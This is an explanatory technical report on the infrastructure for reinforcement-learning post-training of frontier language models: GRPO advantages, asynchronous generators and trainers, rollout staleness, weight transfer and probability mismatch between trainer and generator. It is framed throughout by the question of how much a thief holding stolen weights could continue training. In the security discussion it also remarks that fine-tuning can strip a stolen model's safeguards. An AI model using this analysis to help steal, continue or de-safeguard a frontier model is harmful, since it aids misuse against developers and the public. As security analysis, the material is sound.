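# Infrastructure for Frontier-Scale Reinforcement Learning Post-Training, and Whether Stolen Weights Are Enough to Continue It

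## The training loop and what a copy of the weights leaves out

A large language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers it uses to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers set these numbers in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents. Post-training is everything after that. For models that reason at length or work as coding agents, a large part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the coding ability of today's commercial assistants.

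A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, in a file that can run to terabytes. A thief who copies it does not get the systems that ran the reinforcement learning, so whether the thief could continue the developer's training depends on what those systems do and how hard they are to replace.

### One step of the loop

In pretraining, the data already contain the target. The model predicts each token in a document, and the training system corrects the prediction using the token that actually appears there. In reinforcement learning, the dataset provides only prompts, as Chen and colleagues point out, and the training system has to produce the rest of the signal by running the model and judging its outputs. A stolen copy of such a dataset would be little more than a list of questions, perhaps with an answer key.

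DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a useful example because the Chinese company DeepSeek published its training settings. DeepSeek trained this reasoning model with reinforcement learning alone, starting from a pretrained model and giving it no worked solutions to imitate. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each step used 32 questions from fields such as mathematics and coding. For each question, the policy (the model in its current state of training) generated 16 complete attempts, called rollouts. Each step therefore used 512 rollouts, each up to 32,768 tokens long (65,536 late in the run).

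The processors that write the rollouts form the generator. Generation is by far the slowest stage because they produce text one token at a time. They also record the probability that the policy gave each token it chose. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of runs on one or a few processors, stresses this record because the update needs it later.

A verifier, here a simple program, then scores the model's output. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it compiles the code and runs it against test cases. DeepSeek added a second, smaller check that the model had put its reasoning between the designated tags. Coding agents need a more elaborate setup because the model must be able to edit files and run commands while it works. They act inside an environment, which consists of the task, its tools and its grader,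 and their code runs in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine.

A second group of processors, the trainer, uses the scores to update the weights and sends the new weights to the generator for the next rollouts. Verma insists that this hand-off is part of the algorithm, even though it looks like bookkeeping. If it fails silently, the generator keeps producing rollouts with an old policy, and the trainer's error measure does not show the fault. A little lag is tolerable. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them across 16 updates, so the last batch came from weights that were 15 updates old.

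DeepSeek repeated the step 10,400 times, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. Over the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Turning scores into advantages

A score of 1 means little until one knows how hard the question was. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, handles this by training a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the score that the policy will probably get. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which drops the second network and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. If r_i is the reward of rollout i, its advantage is

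A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group.

If four rollouts for one prompt earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The trainer gives every token in a rollout that rollout's advantage, so it raises the probability of everything in the two correct attempts, including any mistakes the model later corrected, and lowers the probability of everything in the two failures. This crude method works only because, over millions of rollouts, sound steps appear more often in correct attempts than in failed ones.

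If all four earn 1, or all four earn 0, each reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the code has to guard against dividing by it. The model learns nothing from the group, even though it took as much compute to generate as any other. How often this happens depends on how well the difficulty of the prompts matches the model's current ability.

A popular variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division:

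A_i = r_i − mean(r)

The first group then gives +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5. This only rescales the advantages within a group, but it changes the relative size of updates from different groups. For a harder prompt with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58 with the division, and +0.75 and −0.25 without it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for right-or-wrong rewards the size of the GRPO update is the group's standard deviation multiplied by a term for how the correct and incorrect attempts differ. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the standard deviation is squared. If the other term is held fixed, the group with one success in four produces an update 87% as large as the evenly split group's under GRPO and 75% as large under Dr. GRPO. With one success in eight, the figures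 are 66% and 44%.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this extra weight on very hard and very easy questions a bias and introduces Dr. GRPO, which removes it. It is not clear that the extra weight should be removed. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, with 6,000 artificial prompts and no language model, GRPO improved performance on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

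There is a stronger case against the second division in the original GRPO formula, which divides each rollout's contribution by its length. A long wrong answer is therefore penalized less per token than a short one, so the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. In training runs on a small open model, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that GRPO kept lengthening responses after the reward gains had slowed, and that Dr. GRPO substantially shortened the incorrect ones. The paper also checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided by length, although the published PPO formula does not.

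The last piece limits how far one update can go. For each token, the trainer divides the new policy's probability by the one the generator recorded, and stops rewarding further change once that ratio leaves a set band. Verma gives a typical band of about 20% either way, so a token that started at a probability of 10% gets no further push once it reaches 12%. In the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero's successor, DeepSeek set the upper limit at eleven times the old probability. It reported that a low limit discards the training signal from many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one can make training unstable. Many recipes also add a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

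Anyone continuing the training has to make all these choices again, because the finished weights do not record them.

### What is in the file

A weight file holds a list of tensors (arrays of numbers) and their sizes, but not the rest of the training loop. According to one reply to the forum question *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, the tensors usually have informative names and the file may include metadata, which a reader could use to work out much of an undocumented architecture.

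| Missing from the file | Its job in training |
|---|---|
| Optimizer state | Running averages of past corrections, which the trainer uses to size the next one |
| Training code and settings | Turns scores into updates and moves weights to the generator |
| Harness | Gives the model its prompt and tools and carries out its tool calls |
| Tasks | Supply the prompts, and for agents the files and software to work on |
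| Graders | Answer keys, tests and checking programs |
| Reward models | Score outputs for which no exact check exists |
| Evaluation sets | Held-back tasks that reveal whether the model improved or only its training score did |
| Logs of failed runs | Tell engineers which settings and graders went wrong, and how |
| Supplier contracts | Keep new tasks and expert judgements arriving |

Some of these missing pieces matter much more than others. The optimizer state probably matters least, since people who train further on openly published weights normally start with an empty one. The thief doesn't need a separate reference copy either, because the stolen checkpoint can serve as its own reference. GRPO also avoids the second large network that PPO uses, which the thief would otherwise lack.

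Reward models are an intermediate case. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers and another for safety on 106,000 prompts with labelled responses, and a copy of the main model includes neither one's weights. But the helpfulness judgements came from an earlier DeepSeek model, which the company queried four times per pair. Someone with a capable stolen model could use it to produce similar judgements. These would not match the original developer's standards exactly, but many purposes would not require an exact match.

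The logs are more valuable than they may seem because they record mistakes, while published papers mostly describe the runs that worked. Verma describes a first run whose reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the model could not yet attempt the task, and another in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In a third case, a 36-question evaluation ranked the models differently once it was expanded to 500 questions. Verma's runs were tiny by frontier standards, so they cannot show how much time and compute such mistakes would waste on thousands of processors, but it would probably be no less.

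### Finished product or snapshot

The standard argument for guarding weights above everything else comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND argues that the weights are the product of all the expensive inputs, which are computing, training data and algorithmic improvements. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost and needs only the architecture and enough computing to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens. Sella Nevo, the study's first author, said in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that the saving is probably a lot larger than the training cost, because that figure leaves out talent and infrastructure.

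This seems right about the money already spent. A thief would get the benefit of every rollout the developer had paid for without owning any sandboxes. The 2024 study did not address whether the thief could produce the next five million rollouts. It acknowledged that training data and source code are important but left their protection out of its scope.

Warden (2022), in *How Should you Protect your Machine Learning Models and IP?*, takes the opposing view. Warden, an engineer who had helped hundreds of teams ship machine-learning products, compares a model file to a compiled program, and doing anything useful with one to "trying to turn a hamburger back into a cow". Warden argues that the owner of a static model will want to adapt it as the world changes, and that the end result of training is a poor place to start. In Warden's experience, the real barrier to a competitor is the training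 data.

Warden was writing about small models on phones, often compressed in ways that make further training difficult, so part of the argument does not carry over to a full frontier checkpoint. Chen and colleagues took the published weights of two large Chinese models, Qwen3-235B and GLM-5, and ran the whole training loop on them with open-source software and commercial sandboxes. The loop can therefore run without the original developer's infrastructure, but running it does not necessarily improve the model. In the GLM-5 run, the average reward stayed flat because, on average, the model already solved 55% of the problems on every attempt. Chen and colleagues were measuring the system's speed and had little stake in the model's final ability, so this is weak evidence about what a determined team could do. Still, it fits a version of Warden's point in which tasks and graders take the place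 of training data.

RAND has since treated know-how as a separate asset. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say it is found in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and acknowledge that access to the weights can reveal some of it. They also cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If anything like that rate still holds, a checkpoint that nobody improves loses its lead quickly. But the thief may have more than the weights. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee thinks that stolen weights reveal little about research methods beyond the architecture, but adds that an attacker able to take them has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets too.

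Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between using a stolen model and improving it. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested to Nevo that a stolen model would soon fall behind the next generation. He answered that this matters for competition between countries, though even there a theft might be worth years. It matters much less for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer releases a better one. A thief can also remove the model's trained-in safeguards with a modest amount of fine-tuning, which requires almost nothing listed in the table above.

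Improving the model requires most of what is in the table. However, Banerjee imagines a stolen model that makes its holder's own AI research five times faster, and such a model could help write the missing training code, tasks and graders. How much it could help depends on which missing pieces a model can write and which need outside experts or long trial and error. Meanwhile, the developer is still training its own copy with everything in the table, so a thief who wants to stay at the frontier has to match that pace as well as get the loop running.

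## Generating rollouts and updating the model at the same time

In the simplest version of the loop, the generator and the trainer take turns. The trainer waits for a complete batch of rollouts, then the generator waits for the new weights. Both groups of processors cost money even when idle, and these waits largely determine how much reinforcement learning a developer, or a thief, can get from a given number of chips.

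### Why the slowest rollout sets the pace

*Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), Hugging Face's survey of training software, estimates how long the trainer waits for rollouts. A step with 64 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt needs 512 rollouts, or about 16 million tokens if each rollout is 32,000 tokens long. One H100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor (GPU), can run a model with 32 billion parameters at about 1,200 tokens per second, counting all the rollouts it is writing at once. Generating the rollouts therefore takes about 3.7 hours, during which the trainer is idle. Eight H100s would take about 28 minutes if speed grew in proportion. With rollouts of only 2,000 tokens, a single H100 would need 14 minutes, so most of the wait comes from training models to reason at length.

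Real rollouts vary in length, unlike those in the example. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that in some mathematics and coding tasks the longest 1% of rollouts were at least ten times as long as the median. If the median rollout takes three minutes, a batch of 512 will usually contain about five that take half an hour or more, so almost every batch takes at least half an hour even though most of its rollouts finish much sooner. Engineers call these late rollouts stragglers.

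Adding processors does not solve this, because each token depends on the one before it. For each token, a GPU spends most of its time reading the weights and the earlier text from memory, and it can share part of that work among many rollouts. Sheng and colleagues found that generating the next token for 8 rollouts took almost as long as for 64. A GPU with only a few stragglers left therefore stays busy but produces few tokens. Sheng and colleagues also found that generation took up to 83.1% of the total time in the synchronous runs they profiled.

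For agents, environments also cause delays. *ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) timed a small software-engineering run on 32 GPUs. When the environments worked, a step averaged 366 seconds, and text generation took 54% of that time. When some environments failed, the average rose to 513 seconds, and starting environments took up 78% of the rollout time, so faster text generation would not have shortened those steps much.

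### Letting both halves run continuously

The usual remedy is to give the generator and the trainer separate GPUs and put a buffer between them. The generator writes rollouts into the buffer continuously, and the trainer takes a batch whenever enough of them have been scored. Hugging Face found that the 16 open-source libraries it surveyed had converged on this layout, so a thief would not have to invent it. Smaller teams often run both jobs on the same GPUs instead. This takes fewer GPUs and lets the trainer pass updated weights to the generator with almost no overhead, but the two jobs can't run at the same time.

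The shallowest buffer holds one batch. While the trainer works on batch 10, the generator writes batch 11 with the weights it already has. A deeper buffer absorbs longer delays, but its contents get older. The age of a rollout, or its staleness, is the number of updates the trainer has made since the weights that wrote it. It is roughly

staleness ≈ (writing time + waiting time) / time between updates

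If the trainer finishes an update every 5 minutes, a rollout that takes 20 minutes to generate and then waits 5 minutes in the buffer is about five updates old when the trainer uses it. The rollout records how an earlier policy behaved, and the policy being updated may no longer behave that way.

Most systems therefore limit how old a rollout can be. Some cap the number of batches in the buffer, which keeps the generator from running too far ahead of the trainer. Others label every rollout with its policy version and throw away the ones that are too old, which wastes the compute spent on them. Many also reweight old rollouts using the recorded token probabilities.

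New weights usually arrive while hundreds of rollouts are unfinished, and libraries handle this differently. PipelineRL, from ServiceNow, replaces the weights between tokens. According to Hugging Face, the pause lasts a few milliseconds, and the rollout then continues with its later tokens coming from the newer policy. Other libraries stop accepting new work and let the current rollouts finish first, which again means waiting for the slowest ones.

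A third group interrupts the rollouts, loads the new weights and resumes from the saved text. The system then has to recompute the KV cache, which stores the GPU's intermediate results for the text so far, for every interrupted rollout. Sheng and colleagues describe AReaL, a library from Ant Group, as working this way. Hugging Face examined AReaL's code in March 2026 and describes it as letting running rollouts finish, so the design may have changed between versions.

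Resuming a rollout is harder when the model is an agent, because its sandbox has to be preserved too. Chen and colleagues tried resuming rollouts on software-engineering tasks with the open-source library slime. Each resumed rollout continued in a sandbox containing an earlier policy's half-finished edits, which the newer policy might never have made. They suspected that this contributed to the run's low success rate, but did not test it separately.

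The alternative is to start more rollouts than the trainer needs and discard the unfinished ones once a batch is full. This is easy to build, but it systematically removes slow rollouts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *DORA* that the longest attempts contain the most useful reasoning and that dropping them distorts the comparison within each GRPO group.

Even a system that discards nothing has a version of this problem when it starts, because short rollouts finish first and fill the first batches. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a fix that the Korean company Upstage used for a 250-billion-parameter model. Before the first update, the generator produces several batches' worth of rollouts, which gives the long ones time to finish. Each training batch then draws from every length band, taking the oldest rollouts in each band first. If the opening of a long rollout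 is out of date but a large enough share of its tokens is recent, the trainer keeps the rollout and ignores the old tokens when it computes the update.

### Keeping each rollout on one policy

PipelineRL, AReaL (as Sheng and colleagues tested it) and Upstage's system all allow several versions of the policy to generate parts of the same rollout. Laminar and DORA use a single version for each rollout, and still let the trainer continue without waiting for the slowest rollouts.

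Laminar, built at the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, lets each copy of the generator load new weights on its own schedule, so the generators never all have to stop at once. Every generator machine runs a program called a relay worker, which keeps the latest weights in ordinary memory. The trainer sends an update to one relay, then resumes training while the relays copy the update to each other. When a generator finishes its current rollouts, it loads the newest weights from the relay on its own machine.

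This alone would leave many GPUs running only two or three long rollouts each. About every five seconds, a manager program checks for such GPUs and moves their remaining work onto a few machines that run the same policy version. The freed machines then load new weights and start again. In a test with 64 GPUs generating for a 32-billion-parameter model, this repacking raised generation speed by 26% without slowing individual rollouts. The separation also limits the damage from hardware faults. When Sheng and colleagues deliberately shut down one generator machine, training continued and the system replaced it in about four minutes.

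DORA, from the Chinese company Meituan, runs several policy versions side by side, and each rollout uses the same version from start to finish. If the limit is three versions, the system cannot introduce a fourth until the trainer has received every rollout from the oldest one. As old versions run out of work, a scheduler reassigns their GPUs to the newest version and moves any remaining rollouts together with their KV caches. The caches stay valid because each rollout keeps using the same weights. When Hu and colleagues switched off the scheduler on a 560-billion-parameter model, generation took 2.3 times as long as in the plain synchronous system.

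| Source | System and scale | Compared with | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | Laminar, up to 1,024 H800 GPUs, models of 7 to 72 billion parameters | verl, synchronous | 2.56× on average, at most 5.49× |
| Sheng and colleagues | The same | AReaL | 1.39× on average, at most 1.81× |
| Hu and colleagues | DORA, 128 H800 GPUs, 32 billion parameters | Their own synchronous system | 2.12× |
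| Hu and colleagues | The same | Their own version of interrupt-and-resume | 1.11× |
| Hu and colleagues | DORA, 4,096 accelerators, 560 billion parameters | Meituan's synchronous production system | 3.6× to 6.2×, generation only |
| Gao and colleagues | RollArt, 128 GPUs of two types, 32 billion parameters | An improved synchronous system | 2.05× |
| Gao and colleagues | The same | Their own version of AReaL | 1.31× |

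DORA's 6.2× speedup covers only the generation stage. In the smaller tests, generation ran up to 8.2 times faster, but whole steps ran at most 1.93 times faster because the other stages took as long as before. Each team also configured or rewrote the rival systems it tested against. RollArt's lead over AReaL comes largely from sending different tasks to different types of GPU, which is unrelated to staleness.

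These tests include AReaL only as a competitor, but its gain over synchronous training can be estimated by dividing each tested system's speedup over synchronous training by its speedup over AReaL. This makes AReaL about 1.8 times as fast as synchronous training in the tests by Sheng and colleagues, and about 1.6 times as fast in those by Gao and colleagues. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from generating rollouts and updating the model at the same time, with the more sophisticated designs adding a smaller amount. Someone holding stolen weights who used a plain synchronous loop would need perhaps twice the GPU time, which would hurt a team short of chips but not stop it. The penalty grows with the size of the cluster, because extra GPUs don't make the stragglers finish sooner.

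Processing more tokens per second also doesn't guarantee faster learning. On mathematics problems, Sheng and colleagues found that synchronous verl improved the model faster than every asynchronous system tested except Laminar, even though those systems processed more tokens per second. They attribute this to old data and rollouts generated by several policies. Gao and colleagues found the opposite on a mixture of agent tasks, where both AReaL and a simple one-batch-ahead design reached the target score sooner than the synchronous system. Stragglers probably wasted more time there, because both environments and long answers caused delays.

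### The system as a queue

Chen and colleagues treat the arrangement as a queue. The generator adds scored rollouts at one rate and the trainer can remove them at another. If the trainer is faster, the queue empties and the trainer waits. If the generator is faster, the queue grows and the rollouts in it get old.

They measured both rates while training Qwen3-235B, with 64 H200 GPUs in the trainer and 192 in the generator. The trainer could process 2.75 rollouts per second, while the generator delivered 1.95. The share of time the trainer should spend waiting is

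1 − 1.95 / 2.75 ≈ 29%

A batch of 512 rollouts arrives every 263 seconds, and the trainer needs 186 seconds to process it, so the trainer should be idle about 29% of the time. Chen and colleagues measured 30%.

The trainer's idle time wasted only about 7% of the cluster's capacity, because the trainer had just a quarter of the GPUs. If both rates grew in proportion to the number of GPUs, and the training job still fitted on fewer of them, the best split would have been about 207 for generation and 49 for training. That would have delivered 2.1 rollouts per second, a gain of only 8%. The generator probably wasted more. To avoid waiting for stragglers, the system started more rollouts than it needed and discarded 60% of them.

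The second run, which used GLM-5 with 128 GPUs each for training and generation, was seriously imbalanced. The trainer waited 74% of the time, which left about 37% of the whole cluster idle. The generator was busy, but the system rejected much of its output because the tasks were too easy to teach the model anything. Chen and colleagues also report that the trainer's rate was five times the delivered rate. The simple formula would then give a wait of 80%, so it fits this run less well. By the same arithmetic, moving 75 to 85 GPUs from training to generation would have raised the delivered rate by about 60%, again provided the training job still fit on the remaining GPUs.

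The best way to split GPUs between generating rollouts and training may change during a run. During the GLM-5 run, the number of tool calls per rollout rose from 20 to 51 and the model's responses got longer, so each rollout took increasing work to produce. *ReFlow* (Tian, Su et al., 2026) addresses this problem by letting GPUs switch roles during training. Starting the software for a new role normally takes four to six minutes for models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. ReFlow keeps the software for both roles loaded on every GPU, so switching takes seconds.

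Experienced teams have not eliminated the waiting either. Alibaba used RollArt on more than 3,000 GPUs to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for its coding product Qoder, with five GPUs generating for every one training. In the worst iterations the trainer waited up to 62% of the time, and the longest iteration took an hour and a half. Gao and colleagues then used measurements from the run to change the split between training and generation and to improve how the generator reused earlier computation, which together made the first 25 steps 1.66 times as fast. These adjustments depend on the model and tasks, so a team continuing someone else's training would have to take its own measurements.

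### How much staleness learning tolerates

Teams set very different limits on staleness. According to Hugging Face, the Allen Institute for AI's library open-instruct defaults to a limit of 1 but is set to 8 for production runs. Chen and colleagues allowed 16. These numbers are not directly comparable, because some teams count single updates and others count whole iterations. Sheng and colleagues report a maximum staleness of 4 for Laminar, but they count iterations, and each iteration in their speed tests contained 16 updates. So their oldest rollouts could have been about 64 updates behind.

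Some 2026 evidence suggests that learning can tolerate moderate delays. Hu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, allowing rollouts to lag by up to three model versions, and its reward stayed close to that of synchronous training. Interrupt-and-resume with the same limit ended with a lower reward, which is consistent with mixing policies within a rollout being harmful. But a system that stayed just one version behind and never mixed policies also ended with a lower reward. Staleness alone cannot explain that result, so differences of this size may partly reflect chance or other details of the systems.

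Limiting the ratio of new to old probabilities keeps updates stable but only partly corrects old rollouts, and the resulting bias can grow as rollouts get older. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on learning in GRPO-style methods in which, once the size of the updates is under control, delay causes harm through this bias. The harm therefore depends partly on the algorithm, so a better algorithm might reduce it. The paper's own method, which scales down all the rollouts in a group together, did best among the methods that remained stable under long delays in tests on Qwen3 models. However, the proof excludes systems that reject rollouts for arriving late, as many practical systems do.

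Other results favour a tight limit. Gao and colleagues found that allowing two versions of lag instead of one sped up early progress but slightly delayed the later scores. Tian and colleagues argue that a small lag saves little time, while a large one harms the model and saves hardly any more. ReFlow therefore lets the trainer reuse recent rollouts. Simply reusing a fixed share of the previous step's rollouts slowed learning and left the model worse, so ReFlow limits how much of a batch can be reused and gives the reused part less weight. If half the batch is reused at half weight, that half supplies a third of the update. Tian and colleagues report up to 2.06 times the throughput of existing systems on up to 128 GPUs, with similar or better model quality. Reused rollouts are still old, so this method also depends on the model being able to learn from somewhat stale data.

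The disagreement matters less in practice, because a team that did not trust its corrections could keep the limit at one version and lose little speed. When Gao and colleagues raised the limit from one to as many as six, steps became at most 1.22 times as fast, and most of that gain came early.

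## Sending new weights to the generators and keeping probabilities consistent

When the generator and trainer run on separate GPUs, the generator needs the new weights after every update, and both must assign the same probability to each token in a rollout. Engineers have largely solved how to move a terabyte of weights every few minutes. Mismatched probabilities have caused more trouble because they can ruin a run without producing an error message.

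### Moving a trillion weights

A trillion-parameter model takes up about 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter, or 2 terabytes in BF16, the 16-bit format that most trainers use. A cluster with a fast internal network can move that much between updates. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on an open-source training system, gives timings for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 32 machines for training and 32 for generation. Sending a full copy to every generator GPU took 53 seconds. When many trainer GPUs wrote directly into the generators' memory, each sending only the part its target needed, the update took 7 seconds.

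Sending weights between distant data centres is far slower. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites a run in which sending a 62-gigabyte model to scattered generators took 14 minutes on average. At that rate, a terabyte would take almost four hours.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to avoid nearly all of this traffic. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its coding model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, another trillion-parameter model. The generators were in the United States and Europe. After every step, each trainer GPU compares its share of the new weights with the version it last uploaded and puts the compressed difference in ordinary cloud storage. The differences for the whole model total a few gigabytes. Each generator cluster downloads them and rebuilds the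 new weights, so it needs no direct connection to the trainer.

The differences are small because of rounding. The trainer keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights and rounds it to BF16 whenever it runs the model. Miahi and Belilovsky show that a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size usually disappears in this rounding. Adam, the usual optimizer, moves each weight by about the learning rate, which is around 0.000003 in this kind of training. A weight of 0.01 has to move about 0.00004 before its rounded value changes, so it typically needs a dozen or so updates in the same direction, or fewer if it is already close to a rounding boundary. Meanwhile, the small moves add up in the master copy. A stolen BF16 checkpoint would lack the parts of the master weights that rounding removes, but the model never uses them when it runs, so losing them probably matters little.

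Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of BF16 weights stayed identical from one step to the next in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that at least 98% did in models of up to 671 billion. In a 30-billion-parameter model, each step changed over 99% of the 32-bit weights but only 0.6% of the BF16 ones. A higher learning rate would change more of the BF16 weights, but in Miahi and Belilovsky's tests, rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable.

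The changed weights are scattered through the model, so the trainer has to send each one's position as well as its value. Even so, Hu, Zhao and colleagues reduced the transfer by a factor of 60 to 101. Coarser formats round away even more of the changes. In FP8, an 8-bit format, only 0.07% of the weights changed per step. At that rate, a model the size of Composer 2 would have about 680 million changed values. If each value and its position together take three or four bytes, the transfer would be 2 to 3 gigabytes, in line with Cursor's figure.

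The rate varies between runs, though. In *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter*, a 2026 talk, Nan Jiang of the cloud company Modal reported that 0.15% to 0.5% of FP8 weights changed per step in an internal run, which would make the files several times larger. Jiang also pointed out that the rounding argument depends on Adam, and that nobody has established whether it holds for Muon, a newer optimizer that some developers have adopted.

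By default, Miles stores the bitwise difference between weight versions, so applying the same file twice restores the old weights without raising an error. RadixArk therefore has each generator machine check the rebuilt weights against a checksum before loading them. For debugging, Miles can fill the generator's weights with random numbers before the first transfer, which makes any tensor the trainer failed to send easy to spot.

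This removes a serious obstacle for someone holding stolen weights. The trainer still needs a tightly connected cluster, but the GPUs used for generation, which made up between half and five-sixths of the total in the large runs described earlier, could be rented in small batches wherever they were available.

### Same weights, different probabilities

Generators usually run software built to produce text quickly, such as vLLM or SGLang, while trainers run software such as Megatron, which also computes the weight updates. Each program has its own kernels, the GPU programs that carry out operations like matrix multiplication. GPUs round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the kernel, and sometimes on how many rollouts the GPU is handling at once. Many generators also use a lower-precision format than the trainer,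 which adds more rounding.

Let p be the probability that the trainer gives a token and q the probability that the generator gives it, both using the weights that wrote the rollout. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call k = p / q the mismatch ratio. The ratio that the trainer keeps within a band at each update contains it as a factor:

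p_new / q = (p_new / p) × (p / q)

The first factor measures how far training has moved the policy. The second measures only how much the two programs disagree.

Suppose the trainer gives a token a probability of 50% and the generator gives it 60%. The token then appears in rollouts 20% more often than it would under the trainer's version of the policy, so an uncorrected update counts it 20% too heavily. Collecting more rollouts from the same generator does not remove this error, but multiplying the token's contribution by k = 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83 does.

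For most tokens k is very close to 1, but for a few it is far off. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter model. The generator continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer, using the same weights, gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break.

The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. In *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale* (2026), Songlin Jiang, who maintains the training library verl, gives an example with two experts that are almost tied. The generator scores them 0.501 and 0.499, and the trainer scores them 0.498 and 0.502. This tiny difference sends the token to a different expert in the trainer, so the update adjusts an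 expert that the generator didn't use to choose the token.

Such flips are common. When Ma, Zhang and colleagues ran the same text through SGLang and Megatron with a 30-billion-parameter MoE model, about 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer (*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, 2025). The two systems' probabilities for a token differed by more than a factor of two about ten times as often as in a model without experts.

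The damage from this mismatch is hard to measure because many things can make a run collapse. The zero-mismatch study isolated the effect by building a generator, VeXact, whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. On a 30-billion-parameter MoE model, the run with ordinary vLLM got worse after step 280, and its score on held-out mathematics problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run reached 0.534. Both runs used a simple algorithm without GRPO's clipping, so the result is close to a worst case.

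Clipping did not prevent GRPO's reward from falling in a second test, on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. When the trainer used its own probabilities for the old policy instead of the generator's, the reward fell to almost zero after about 1,665 steps. When it used the generator's recorded probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4, compared with 0.93 with VeXact. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* attributes the second failure to the trainer improving its own version of the policy in ways that do not carry over to the generator. In the first ten steps of another small run, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage, compared with none with VeXact.

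### Reweighting and discarding tokens

Weighting every token by its exact k removes the bias in that token's contribution, although not the bias in which earlier text the generator produced. The drawback is noise. Yu and colleagues show why with the identity

k = p + (1 − p) × e^ε

where ε is the difference between the log-odds that the trainer and the generator give the token. If the odds differ by a factor of 5, a token with p = 0.99 has a ratio of only 1.04, while a token with p = 0.1 has a ratio of 4.6. A few uncertain tokens can therefore dominate an update. In one trained MoE model, exact weighting made the theoretical bound on the update's error more than twenty times as large as the bound without weighting.

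Practical methods accept some bias to reduce the noise. Truncation caps the importance weight, at 2 by default in Miles. IcePop, from Inclusion AI's *Every Step Evolves* (2025), leaves the weight unchanged if it falls within a band and drops the token otherwise. For the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, the band ran from 0.5 to 5.

| Mismatch ratio k | Exact weight | Truncated at 2 | IcePop |
|---|---|---|---|
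| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

IcePop keeps the trainer from learning from very large disagreements, on the reasoning that they reflect the software more than the token. Inclusion AI also proves that, under certain conditions, the mismatch grows by at least a constant factor at every step, which would explain why runs can look healthy for a long time before they fail. IcePop beat truncation on a 16.8-billion-parameter model and stabilized Ring-1T, but Inclusion AI says the remaining numerical differences could still cause instability.

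Yu and colleagues object that any fixed limit mostly affects uncertain tokens, because the same numerical disagreement changes their ratios much more. Their method caps k more tightly when the trainer is more confident, and it had the best average score on mathematics benchmarks for all three MoE models they tested. But for very confident tokens, the cap became narrower than the rounding error in the stored probabilities, which cut average accuracy from 34.8% to 29.0% until they set a minimum width.

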